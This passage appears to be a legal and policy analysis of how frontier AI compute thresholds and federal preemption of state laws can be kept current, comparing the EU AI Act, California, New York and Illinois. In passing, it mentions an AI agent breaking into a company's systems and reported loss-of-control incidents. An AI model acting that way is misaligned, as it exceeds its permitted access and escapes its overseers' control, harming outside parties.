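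The hypothetical developer in the expiry-date example saves $40 million a year from a ban on state laws. Suppose reporting an incident raises its chance of losing the ban for a year by 20 percentage points. Reporting then costs it $8 million on average. If it hides the incident and the government finds out 72 days after the deadline, the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day comes to $72 million. Hiding the incident pays only if the chance of getting caught is below about one in nine. Courts rarely impose the maximum, so that threshold would be higher in practice, and protecting employees who report incidents would matter as much as the size of the fine.

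Aviation rules protect people who report honestly, as well as penalizing those who stay silent. Federal law bars the use of the safety board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. Congress could offer AI developers similar protection for prompt and complete reports, but the protection should not cover harm done to outsiders. A police department misled by a false tip, or a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into, should still be able to sue.

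The default can also make developers more willing to report incidents. If the ban on state laws ends only when the Under Secretary fails to act, a developer that reports an incident keeps its protection from those laws as long as the agency acts.

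## How the EU and California keep their frontier AI rules current

The European Union and three American states already regulate frontier AI, and most of their laws include some way to update the rules as the technology changes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the closest foreign parallel to the ceiling that Congress is considering. It applies in all 27 member countries and largely prevents their governments from adding restrictions, except on a few subjects such as workers' rights and national security. France, for example, can't write better rules for the most capable models if the EU's go out of date.

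### A presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's computing threshold for this class is a tenth of the American one. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, as the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

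Developers can contest this presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission then decides whether to accept it. Under the FRONTIER Act and the three state laws, by contrast, the threshold alone determines whether a model counts as frontier.

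An outdated presumption should therefore burden developers of harmless models less than an outdated definition would, but it makes more work for the Commission, which has to judge each model separately.

### How the Commission can move the threshold

A delegated act lets the European Commission change technical details of an EU law without a new law. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt one when the threshold needs to change to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It can also add benchmarks or set further thresholds alongside the first, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

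Article 97, reproduced in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts named by each member country, adopts the act, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can rewrite it. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which gives larger countries more weight. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

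If the Commission adopted a new threshold on February 1, 2027, it would apply to developers by May, or by August at the latest. American agencies rarely move that fast. The FDA took about seven and a half years to replace its first rule requiring picture warnings on cigarettes after a court struck it down.

The power runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and the Commission must report on its use about nine months before the term ends. It then renews for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. By contrast, the American surveillance powers and state tax bans with expiry dates ended if Congress did nothing. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though any threshold already in effect would remain in force.

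National governments therefore have more influence over the EU's ceiling than American states would have over a federal one. They can use the Council to block changes they dislike, but they can't propose changes, so the procedure protects them better against bad updates than against a failure to update.

Article 51(3) also gives no date for updating the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads it as a statutory duty to update when necessary, but the Commission decides when that is. An older case suggests how hard the duty would be to enforce. A 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to define hormone-disrupting chemicals in a delegated act by December 2013. The Commission missed the date and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, but the Commission did not produce the definition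 until September 2017, almost four years late. Sweden could point to a missed deadline, whereas a government suing over the AI threshold would have to convince judges that a change had become necessary, a technical judgment that courts usually leave to the Commission.

### Designating a smaller model

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it must consider:

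- the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also revise the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act.

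This would fill the gap left by the FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold. If developers learned to produce a dangerous ability with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission could designate the first model that had it, without changing the rule for anyone else. But the Commission has to find the model first. A company below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, and a small developer may attract little attention until many people are using its model.

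The scientific panel that is supposed to help the Commission started late. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2025 that the Commission expected to be able to act on the panel's alerts starting that August, although applications to join were open until mid-September. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026. At the panel's second regular meeting, on November 23, members were still working out the scope of their first projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about this year's loss-of-control incidents. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far.

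### Sixteen months of discussion

The threshold dates from 2023. By July 2025 it already looked outdated, and the Commission was preparing to brief governments on changing it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted it raised to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on AI risk, also supported a revision.

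The Commission's research arm published six reports that October, which covered the compute threshold among other subjects (MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025)). An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, although it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

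In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of the Act from the end of July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted or published any change since. The discussion has therefore lasted more than sixteen months without a formal step, although the formal steps would take only three to six months.

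There are innocent explanations for the delay. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, so a wrong threshold mattered less before then. Its staff also had to write the guidelines and start supervising companies. But the law did not require them to finish, and it is easy to put off using a power that has no deadline.

The right number is also unclear, since the arguments for raising and for lowering the American threshold apply here too. At the slower rate in the earlier example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would need fewer than even the EU's threshold in 2029. The EU could satisfy both sides by raising the threshold and designating dangerous models that fall below it. The February priorities are therefore a little worrying, because they favored relieving companies over catching smaller models.

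CERRE (2025), a Brussels research center on regulation, criticized reliance on a single quantity such as computing power. On that view, a new number would go out of date like the old one. The Commission could address much of this criticism without new legislation because it already has the power to add benchmarks.

### Reviews, guidelines and the code of practice

Article 112 requires several reviews of the AI Act, but none specifically of the compute threshold. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. By August 2028 it must evaluate the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, proposing amendments where appropriate.

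A four-year cycle is far too slow for frontier models, so most updates in the meantime will have to come from less formal documents. The Commission can revise its guidelines at any time, with no waiting period, and the Parliament and the Council can't block the changes. The Act gives no figure for when a model counts as general-purpose, but the 2025 guidelines put it at roughly 10²³ operations. Guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, though, so they don't bind the courts and can't change the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51.

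The code of practice goes into more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the AI Office published it in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and other leading developers signed it. Meta refused, and companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. The AI Office is supposed to encourage review of the code as standards develop. Revising it doesn't require a vote in any parliament, but a much stricter version might lose signatories.

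The general wording of the Act's duties may do more to keep it current than either document. A developer must evaluate its model with tools "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty grows as testing improves. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes, in discussing Anthropic's Mythos, that the Act's description of systemic risk also mentions offensive cyber abilities. European officials could therefore respond to Mythos under the existing text, while the American sponsors had to add cyber weapons to their bill.

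### What the Omnibus changed

The EU can also amend the Act itself, as it did in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the omnibus on November 19, 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU technology rules. The Parliament adopted it on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It took effect on July 27, a little over eight months after the proposal.

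The main purpose of the Omnibus was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which would have started to apply on August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

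Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She objects that the Act regulates too much, but someone who thinks it regulates too little could make the same criticism, since the legislature reopened the law without changing its main rule for frontier models.

Three institutions agreed on a new law in eight months. The Commission can move the threshold largely on its own, but didn't do so in twice that time. The most likely reason for the difference is that the high-risk rules had a start date. Companies and governments would have faced duties they weren't ready for on August 2, and the Omnibus arrived six days before then. Congress renewed its credit reporting law in 2003 for much the same reason, with four weeks to spare. One European case doesn't prove much, but it supports setting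 a deadline for any duty to revise a threshold.

The legislature also rejected the Commission's proposal to start the high-risk rules once the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as outer limits. The final law has only the fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, and companies shouldn't count on another extension. A fixed date is easier to plan around and, unlike the American clause on toilets, doesn't depend on an official announcement. But the standards may not be ready in December 2027 either.

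### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, uses the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update these definitions. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

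The department can recommend a higher or lower threshold to the legislature, which would need to pass a bill to change it. Even if everyone cooperates, an ordinary update takes about a year. If the department recommended a change on the last permitted day, legislators could introduce a bill in February, pass it by September and send it to the governor, and the new definition would normally apply from January 2028. An urgent bill can take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

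The law also limits what the department is likely to recommend. The definition of a frontier model is supposed to cover models "at the frontier" of AI development, rather than dangerous ones. If an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today becomes possible with a fraction of that, a model using the smaller amount won't be at the frontier, and the department will have little basis for including it. The Commission has likewise described the EU threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models, but the EU can also designate smaller ones.

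The department must also match any federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed a law and a federal official kept raising the federal threshold, the department would have a reason to recommend raising California's too, and the state would lose some of its value as an independent check.

Beyond its legal force, the yearly report still makes it harder for legislators to do nothing, because they would have to ignore a published warning that the definitions no longer work. The June federal draft included a similar reporting duty, but the July bill dropped it.

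### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It provides for rulemaking, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with the June federal draft. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, will write the rules. The office can set details such as what a report must contain and change them later without going back to the legislature.

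New York's regulator probably can't move the RAISE Act's compute threshold, because the legislature wrote the number into the statute. New York's courts have also been strict about agencies that make large policy choices. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down a broad smoking ban that a public health council had adopted after the legislature failed to agree on one. A rule that brought a whole new class of companies under the RAISE Act could face the same objection.

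Changing the statute would be slow. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and legislators amended it in early 2026. It will start to apply nearly nineteen months after the first vote.

Illinois seems to have the weakest updating power of the three states. The Future of Privacy Forum noted California's review of definitions and New York's rulemaking but mentioned neither mechanism for Illinois's SB 315. Bullock also complains that no Illinois agency has explicit power to define a proper audit. If auditors settle on a superficial method, the state may have to pass another law to correct it.

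Illinois and New York require large developers to keep filings about their ownership and business up to date, so officials should at least know which companies the laws cover. Those two states and California also require large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. This duty works even if officials do nothing, because companies must reconsider their methods as their models change. How much the review improves a framework depends on the company, since a careless one can reread it and change very little.

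### Who decides, in which direction and how fast

| | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Regular review of the threshold | Shortest likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | None | 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts a change |
| California | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Every year from January 2027 | About a year after a recommendation |
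| New York | The legislature, while an agency can write rules on details | Up or down | None apparent | A year or more |
| Illinois | The legislature | Up or down | None apparent | A year or more |

The EU has the best arrangement on paper. An expert body can raise or lower the threshold within months, elected politicians can block the change, and a model below the threshold can still be brought under the rules. But the EU sets no deadline for reviewing the threshold. California does, but it leaves any change to a legislature that may not act. It would be simple to combine the two by requiring the official who can change the threshold to publish a decision every year, with reasons, on whether to raise, lower or keep it.

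If the Commission neglects the threshold, the EU's 27 national governments can complain to it in the Council and even take it to court. Congress can't copy this protection, and American states under a federal ceiling would have no seat in a body like the Council. An American version would therefore need another safeguard, which strengthens the case for letting states sue over a missed decision or regain their own powers.

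It is too early to tell how well any of these arrangements works. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model developers only on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. California's department has not yet made a recommendation, and New York's office has not yet enforced its law. The first useful evidence should come in 2027, when California's legislators either act on the department's advice or don't. In Europe, if the Commission raises its threshold, it will matter whether it also designates any smaller models.

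## Legal limits on moving thresholds and lapsing preemption

The European Parliament can block a new compute threshold without the agreement of the national governments. Congress could not give the House the same power over a threshold set by a federal agency, because the Supreme Court ruled out one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his visa, and in 1975 the House reversed their decision under a statute that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that when Congress changes people's legal rights, it must pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president.

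A veto by a single committee would fail for the same reason, as would a clause that gave states back their power whenever a House committee declared the federal rules out of date.

The Court struck down the veto but left the rest of the statute in force, so officials kept a power that Congress had meant to supervise. A court could likewise strike down a lapsing clause but keep the ban on state laws, which would make a temporary ban permanent. The statute should therefore provide that the ban ends if a court strikes down the lapsing clause.

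Congress can still delay a new threshold, say for 60 days, while it considers passing a law to block it. It can also use the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both chambers cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the president signs. Congress did this to a federal broadband privacy rule in 2017. According to a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the measure's supporters noted that internet providers would still have to obey state privacy rules. An agency may not reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form without a new law, so if Congress canceled a lower compute threshold in 2028, the Under Secretary might be unable to restore it in 2030, even if the danger had become clearer.

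### How far an agency may move the line

If Congress limited preemption to models that federal rules cover, lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would impose federal duties on the models in between and displace state laws on the same subjects. The Commerce Department official who changed the threshold would also be moving the boundary between federal and state power.

The Constitution probably allows moving thresholds and lapsing preemption if Congress gives enough guidance. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Phone companies pay into the fund, and the FCC sets the rate. The challengers argued that Congress had handed its legislative power to the FCC.

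The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the limits of its power, and the Court has found only two statutes that failed this test, both in 1935. Congress did not need to set a maximum rate. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that a $5 trillion cap on FCC collections would hardly limit the agency.

Kagan's reasoning on changing technology is even more useful to a drafter. The statute describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must revisit as technology advances. The challengers thought this gave the agency unlimited discretion. Kagan replied that if Congress had promised a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change the services because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same.

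The FRONTIER Act already has a criterion of this kind, since each threshold must best capture the models and companies that present catastrophic risk. A power to lower the threshold under that criterion would probably survive a court challenge. But the Court expects more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy, and three justices would have applied a stricter test to the FCC. Congress could reduce the remaining legal risk by limiting the size of each change, for example to a factor of ten.

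Congress should also leave the final decision on thresholds to a government official. The FCC relies on a private company to calculate the figures behind its rate, and the Court allowed this because the company answers to the FCC, which can revise the figures. An industry body could likewise recommend a threshold to the Under Secretary, but a law that let it set one for its competitors would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

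### Saying it in the statute

The statute's wording poses a greater legal risk than the Constitution does. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped requiring courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now decide for themselves what power Congress gave the agency.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. A court deferred to the department in 2011, but the department would be less likely to win today. An agency's definition is much safer from such challenges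 if the statute expressly tells the agency to define the term.

Express authority can still be too narrow. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and the controls were ineffective for several years. An Under Secretary who could change only the number of training operations in the threshold could face the same problem if training computation stopped being a good guide to danger.

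A very broad power could also be challenged under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. If the Under Secretary replaced the compute threshold with a test of what models can do, companies could argue that Congress had never clearly allowed it. The safest statutory text would name both methods and let the Under Secretary use either.

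Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of LawAI recommended a similar combination to a California working group, in comments that appear in Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. They consider compute a good initial filter because a company can estimate it before training begins. They would add capability tests, which track risk more closely but are harder to run well. These tests generally can't be run until a model exists, so a company can't use them to determine in advance whether the law will apply.

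An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models trained with less compute that were expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded capable models that were cheap to train. It also told a state agency to set new compute thresholds from 2027 but kept the old ones in force if the agency did nothing.

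Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, but they acknowledge objections to it. Companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will overreach, and agencies may lack the expertise. To reduce surprises, Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals. To limit overreach, they recommend a purpose clause stating what future updates are for. One of their example clauses would limit updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain and models that substantially increase a named risk. Another would tell the regulator to exclude models it confidently believes pose little danger.

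They answer the third objection by calling for an official body with the data, staff and outside experts to make updates, including between scheduled reviews. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, favors giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write a capability-based definition with the private sector and update it regularly.

A purpose clause would also help with preemption. It would give a court the guidance that Kagan looked for, and states could cite it if the Under Secretary moved the threshold mainly to displace their laws.

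### Regulating companies, not legislatures

Congress may override state laws, but it may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 statute had forbidden most states to authorize sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court struck down the ban because it restricted what laws states could pass and did not regulate bettors or bookmakers. To count as preemption, a provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulate private parties.

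A Yale Journal on Regulation post on state AI laws explains that federal marijuana law passes that test because it makes possession a federal crime and doesn't depend on the states to punish it. A federal law can also pass the test by giving companies a right. The 1978 statute that deregulated airlines forbids states to regulate fares, and the Court in *Murphy* read it as giving airlines a federal right to set their own.

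The July version of the FRONTIER Act imposes duties on frontier developers, so its ban on state laws should hold up in court for them. The ban is harder to defend for developers below the threshold, who have no federal duties, but a court would probably treat it as giving them a right to be free of certain state requirements, like the right airlines have. The Yale post doubts that *Murphy* would defeat even a bare moratorium on state AI laws. Hung (2026) sees a real tension between state autonomy and the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, and prefers a cooperative system.

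A drafter can avoid most of the legal argument by making developers the subject of the preemption clause. "No developer shall be subject to a state audit rule" is safer wording than "No state shall enact an audit rule."

Under *Murphy*, Congress also could not require states to pass a replacement law when federal preemption lapsed. Congress could still specify the standard a state may enforce, as it did for light bulbs in California and Nevada, as long as each state remained free to do nothing.

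### Whether old state laws wake up

If a federal law preempted California's SB 53 in 2027 and the preemption lapsed in 2031, the question would be whether California could enforce SB 53 immediately or would have to pass it again.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered a similar question in *In re Rahrer* (1891). Kansas banned alcohol, but in 1890 the Court had held that states could not stop an importer from selling liquor in its original package. Congress responded with a law, effective August 8, 1890, that made imported liquor subject to state law on arrival. The next day Charles Rahrer, an agent for a Missouri firm, sold a keg of beer and a pint of whisky in Topeka. He argued that the ban could not apply to him unless Kansas passed it again.

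The Court disagreed. It reasoned that the Kansas law had never been void, but had been unable to reach certain goods until Congress "removed the obstacle". Rahrer's liquor had arrived before the new federal law took effect, but the Court saw nothing retroactive in applying the Kansas ban to a sale made afterward. By the same reasoning, a revived state AI law could apply to the release of a model that a company had trained while federal law preempted the state law.

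The old bankruptcy cases are closer precedents for lapsing preemption than *Rahrer*, which concerned an obstacle in the Constitution itself rather than a preemption clause. In the nineteenth century, federal bankruptcy law repeatedly displaced state insolvency laws, and Congress repeatedly repealed it. In 1879 the Maine Supreme Judicial Court wrote that a federal law merely suspends the state laws, which "at once revive and need not be re-enacted" after repeal. A California court also treated the state laws as suspended in *Lewis v. County Clerk*.

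Twentieth-century authority is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In the early 1950s, after Congress lifted a federal bar on certain state price-fixing laws, New Jersey's highest court held that the state did not have to pass its law again. After the Energy Department lifted preemption in 2010, state limits on toilet water use that had been enacted earlier also took effect.

State law can keep a suspended statute from taking effect again after preemption ends. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, but Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2025 that the state's 1849 abortion ban was unenforceable because the legislature had implicitly repealed it by later passing detailed abortion laws. A state that rewrote its AI laws to fit around federal preemption might lose its suspended laws in the same way.

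States could prepare by passing standby laws, which take effect only if preemption ends. Thirteen states had such laws on abortion in place when the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*. Standby laws suit legislatures with short sessions, and they let companies see in advance which state rules would apply if preemption lapsed.

A federal clause can prevent this. According to *In re Damon*, a Maine man argued that the state's insolvency law was void because the legislature had passed it in February 1878, while the federal bankruptcy act was still in force. That act hadn't expressly forbidden states to pass laws, but the June 2026 AI draft would have.

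A dormant law also becomes outdated. If SB 53 became enforceable again in 2031, it would still have its 2025 definitions unless California had updated them in the meantime. A standby law should therefore let a state agency set the details when the law takes effect.

### Who decides that a rule is stale

Congress can make a ban on state laws depend on a date or a later event, so the choice of trigger is mainly practical.

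| Trigger | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A missed date | Nobody has to | The agency can meet the date with an empty update |
| An agency finding | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary may never make it |
| A court finding | Federal judges | It may take years, and courts may disagree |

A missed date is the easiest trigger to apply and the hardest to dispute. The pause in the chemicals law ended that way. But the date should not depend on an earlier official step. President Trump's December 2025 order gave several agencies until March 11, 2026 to act against state AI laws. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department had done so by late June. The FCC's task was due 90 days after the Commerce Department published a list of burdensome state laws, so the FCC had no deadline while Commerce was late. The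 FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary in the Commerce Department too.

An agency finding brings in more expertise, but officials would have to declare their own rule inadequate. A state could petition for the finding and sue if the Under Secretary refused. Judges would ask whether the refusal was reasonable on the evidence. They still defer considerably to agencies on technical judgments, because *Loper Bright* changed how courts interpret statutes but did not change how they review facts.

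A court finding would avoid that conflict of interest. But judges are poorly suited to decide whether a safety test still works on current models before any expert body has done so. The issue would also come up every time a company sued to block a state law, and a court in Texas could find the federal rule current while one in California found it outdated.

A dispute over fuel economy shows how an undefined term can cause this trouble. Federal law bars state fuel economy rules while a federal standard is "in effect". In 2025 Congress repealed the penalties for violating the standards for cars and light trucks but left the standards on the books. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Does Federal Law Still Preempt State Standards Relating to Fuel Efficiency?* argues that a standard nobody has to obey is no longer in effect, so states may act. That reading is reasonable because Congress could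 have barred state rules from the outset if it preferred no regulation to state regulation. The standards remain formally in force, though, so a state that relied on the argument would risk losing in court.

The triggers work better together. If preemption ended on a fixed date unless the Under Secretary published a reviewable finding that the rule was still adequate, the agency would have to justify continued preemption, without anyone having to prove that the rule was outdated.

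### A model clause

The text below is a hypothetical section for a federal AI law. "Currency finding" is an invented term for the Under Secretary's finding that a rule is up to date.

> (a) No developer shall be subject to a State requirement on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting to the extent that a federal requirement under this Act addresses the same risk and is enforceable against that developer for the same model.
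>
> (b) Subsection (a) shall cease to apply to a federal requirement two years after the requirement takes effect or the Under Secretary last publishes a currency finding on it, whichever is later. The federal requirement shall remain in force.
>
> (c) A currency finding is a determination, made after public comment and on recent evidence, that a federal requirement is adequate for the catastrophic risks of current models.
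>
> (d) A State may challenge a currency finding in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. If the court sets the finding aside, subsection (b) shall apply as if the Under Secretary had not published it.
>
> (e) A State may enact a law at any time to operate when subsection (a) does not apply. The State may enforce that law for three years after any later currency finding.
>
> (f) If a court holds subsection (b) invalid, subsection (a) shall have no effect.

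Subsection (b) starts the clock when the requirement takes effect. Otherwise, an Under Secretary who never made a finding could claim that the clock had never started. The Energy Department made a similar argument about light bulbs.

| Phrase | Weak point |
|---|---|
| "No developer shall be subject to" | It satisfies *Murphy* but gives companies a federal right they can use to sue a state before it enforces anything |
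| "addresses the same risk" | Companies will describe the federal rule's subject broadly, as the railroads did |
| "is enforceable" | A rule can be enforceable on paper when the office has no one to enforce it |
| "two years" | Rulemaking can take longer than that, and Congress could extend the date in a spending bill |
| "recent evidence" | Developers hold most of the evidence, and "recent" needs a number, such as 12 months |
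| "adequate" | Judges will usually accept the agency's view unless its reasoning is poor |
| "current models" | An official could look only at models above the compute threshold, so the text should mention smaller ones |
| "sets the finding aside" | A court sometimes leaves a flawed decision in place while the agency repairs it, which would keep the states out |
| "enact a law at any time" | A law written years before a lapse may be as outdated as the federal rule |
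| "three years" | Companies would face two sets of rules after the federal one had caught up |
| "shall have no effect" | A state that disliked the ban could attack subsection (b) in order to bring down subsection (a) |

Industry would probably fight hardest over the three-year period in subsection (e), because companies could face state duties for years even if the Under Secretary were only briefly late. Congress could shorten the period to one year, but state legislatures would then have less reason to pass standby laws. Congress could instead limit which state laws qualify, for example to those that cover only the risk the federal rule had failed to address.
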